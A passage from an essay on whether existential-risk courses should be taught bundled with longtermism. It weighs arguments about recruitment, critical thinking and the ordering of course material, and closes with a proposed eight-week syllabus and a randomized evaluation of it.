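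MacAskill made a different argument in his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He thinks people should promote what they fundamentally care about, because the best means of achieving it can change. If campaigners persuade people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, someone who cares only about her own survival might learn how much advanced AI could do for her and decide the danger was worth accepting. Bostrom's calculations about superintelligence show how a person could reach that conclusion. She might also ignore the possibility that people control AI successfully but use it to lock in bad values, which MacAskill thinks could eliminate much of the future's value.

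Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave an example from the movement's history. In the early 2010s, effective altruists mostly funded global health charities. If they had taught newcomers only that these charities were effective, and not how to compare causes, the movement might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Someone who learns only that existential risk is high might be equally slow to notice a more important cause.

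A reader of MacAskill's reply answered that nobody will work on AI risk without first accepting that AI is dangerous, and that accepting longtermism doesn't make this easier. Teaching longtermism first therefore gives people two things to accept where one might be enough. MacAskill's principle is also advice for advocates, whereas a teacher's students have not come to adopt her goals. She may still have deep convictions about the subject, and Alexander agrees that longtermist philosophers should say that they are longtermists. MacAskill concluded that both ideas deserve more attention and that people should try promoting each to see how it does.

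A psychology professor who joined the discussion thought longtermism could also give people hope, since a course only about disasters may leave students anxious or resigned. This is plausible, but a teacher can offer hope in other ways, such as by showing that past efforts to eradicate a disease or limit nuclear weapons succeeded.

### Arguments against

The main danger of teaching them together is that students who reject longtermism will also dismiss the risk. If 60 of 100 students think a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, 40 accept longtermism, and the two beliefs are independent, only 24 students hold both. A teacher who presents longtermism as the reason to prevent extinction gives the other 36 worried students no reason they accept for acting on their worry. If they then dismissed the risk, they would be wrongly rejecting a conclusion because one argument for it fails.

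Nobody has measured how often students make this mistake. Defenders of bundled courses can reply that a good teacher will warn against it, and that one sentence may be enough. But students can easily forget the warning if the order of the course, the readings and the discussion questions all suggest otherwise. Alexander's advice has the advantage of directing students' objections to whether the danger is real. Debating whether anyone can predict the year 30,000 does not teach them how a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

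Students can also make the opposite mistake. A student frightened by Ord's estimate of the risk may think she has accepted longtermism, because the course covered it the week before. Someone may later argue that, as a longtermist, she should support a refuge for 5,000 people. But she has agreed only that she doesn't want her family to die, and the refuge would do almost nothing for them.

On Ord's broad definition, many people who fear extinction are longtermists of some kind, so a teacher who tells them so might be right. Students can benefit from discovering what their concerns commit them to, but they can do so only by considering cases in which longtermism and concern for the living lead to different conclusions. If every example in the course is a pandemic or a war that would kill everyone, both lead to the same conclusion, and students cannot tell which one they hold.

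Bundled courses can also leave out other ethical views. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, people most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Only the duty to future generations is close to longtermism, and even that is not an argument about how many people could live. A bundled course may never discuss the other reasons, even if one of them is why a student cares about extinction.

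Bundled courses do assign critics, and any eight-week course has to leave out a great deal. But most of the assigned critics explain why the longtermist argument might fail without offering another account of why extinction would be bad. A student could read several of them and conclude that the only alternative to longtermism is indifference to extinction.

The reasons for leaving a subject out of a course also matter. When a member of the Effective Altruism Forum proposed adding s-risks to the movement's introductory programme, one reader replied that the subject was speculative and strange enough to put off newcomers, and that a short course might encourage reckless ideas about reducing such risks. Another was reluctant to require a reading on it without better introductory material. Teachers of almost any course might omit a subject for lack of good material, but only a recruiter would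 omit one for fear that people would lose interest in the movement.

The last objection is that a course may recruit people while claiming to inform them. The commenter who questioned Cambridge's course raised this, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff had a related worry that participants might feel obliged to agree. Recruitment can be harmless when people know about it. Medical schools hope their students will become doctors, and applicants understand that. But someone who joins a reading group to learn about pandemics may not know that its organisers also hope to change her moral views.

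### Understanding, ethics and recruitment

Whether teaching them together is justified depends on what the course is for. Students who want to understand existential risk as a field need to know what longtermism is, because many researchers in the field are longtermists and their definitions and priorities often reflect that. They also need to know that other researchers came to the field from physics, public health or climate science. Teaching both ideas in one course is reasonable for this purpose, but presenting longtermism as the reason for studying existential risk misrepresents why people work in the field.

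An ethics course has more reason to teach the two together. The longtermist argument has clear premises, real consequences and serious objections, and extinction makes students think about population ethics, expected value and what people owe to the dead. A teacher can begin with longtermism if the students will examine its premises critically, as those on the Global Priorities Institute's graduate syllabus do. Teaching the two together is a poor choice when students spend one week on longtermism and then assume it for the rest of the term. By the end, students should be able to give the best case for preventing extinction that someone who rejects longtermism could accept, and the best longtermist case for working on something else.

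Message tests are directly relevant only to recruitment, and even there they don't settle much. A virologist who might improve the detection of new diseases has to be convinced that pandemics are dangerous and that her work could help, but her view of the far future hardly matters. A grant-maker choosing between vaccines and refuges does need such a view, because the choice depends on how much she values people who do not yet exist. One forum commenter similarly recommended telling mid-career professionals just that existential risk is high, while introducing students who might become deeply involved in the movement to effective altruism first, then longtermism, then existential risk.

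This is a coherent plan for a movement that wants people who can reconsider its priorities, and a reason for university groups to be open about it. The students are young, often have no other teacher in the subject, and meet organisers who want them to join. Organisers can recruit without misleading anyone if they say in the first session that they hope some participants will change their careers, and treat those who finish unconvinced as having done the course properly.

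### A different order

A teacher who wants to cover both ideas without making one depend on the other could use the following eight-week outline.

| Weeks | Unit | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The risks and the evidence for them | For each danger, estimate separately the chance that it kills billions of people and the chance that it kills everyone, and explain what the estimates are based on |
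| 4–5 | Several moral grounds for concern | Write the case for preventing extinction from the point of view of someone who counts only the living, then from that of someone who values humanity, its unfinished work or its duties to the past |
| 6–7 | Longtermism and its critics | Identify each premise of the argument, find the best objection to it, and work out how the conclusion changes if the danger never ends |
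| 8 | Cases where the grounds disagree | Advise a government or donor on the same decision from each point of view |

The first unit contains no moral theory, so students who later reject longtermism will already have their own view of how likely a catastrophe is. It should cover sceptical forecasters as well as Ord. It should also cover at least one danger that is terrible but unlikely to end humanity, because students will otherwise tend to treat every global catastrophe as an existential one.

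The second unit could begin with the basic version of Schubert, Caviola and Faber's question. Students would answer it privately, then answer the versions about childlessness and the wonderful future, and explain any change in their answers. A student who changes her answer because humanity's knowledge would be lost learns something about her own values that she would not learn from being told Parfit's answer. The unit should also include someone like Finneron-Burns, who thinks that a voluntary and painless end would wrong nobody.

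By the time students reach longtermism in week 6, they have other reasons for concern to compare it with. Two weeks is enough to cover the numbers, the person-affecting view, fanaticism and Thorstad's objections, though not in depth. Students should also read a longtermist who prioritizes something other than survival, so that they don't think the theory has only one practical conclusion.

For the last week, Alexander's post has a useful case that he invented to make the two approaches disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all 10 billion people then alive. Suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths, so someone who adds up harms to the living will be indifferent. A longtermist will strongly prefer to prevent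 the war, and so may someone who values humanity for its own sake.

The teacher can then change one detail, so that the war would kill 9 billion people but the survivors would certainly recover. Preventing it is now worth only as much as averting 90 million deaths. The person who counts the living should now choose to relieve poverty, and the longtermist has little reason left to disagree. Alexander doubts that anyone will really face such a neat choice, but an invented case can separate reasons that real cases mix together. Students could then discuss a real dispute, such as whether to pay for refuges.

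This order has drawbacks. Three weeks is too short to cover any of the dangers well, and students who want to work on pandemics would learn more from a course on pandemics. Beginning with frightening material could also make students less critical of the arguments that follow. A teacher who wanted to lead students to longtermism could still do so by choosing readings that make the other moral grounds look weak.

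A university or an online programme with many groups could test whether the order makes a difference by randomly assigning some groups to the bundled order and others to this one, using the same readings as far as possible. Organisers would ask students about the risks and about longtermism before the course, at the end, and six months later. The most important comparison would be between students who reject longtermism in each version, to see whether those who took the bundled course care less about preventing a catastrophe.

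The main obstacle is the number of students needed. Organisers would need roughly 400 in each version to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of several that Syropoulos and colleagues found. They would need more to compare only students who reject longtermism. No single reading group is that large, but the organisers of a shared curriculum could combine results from many groups.
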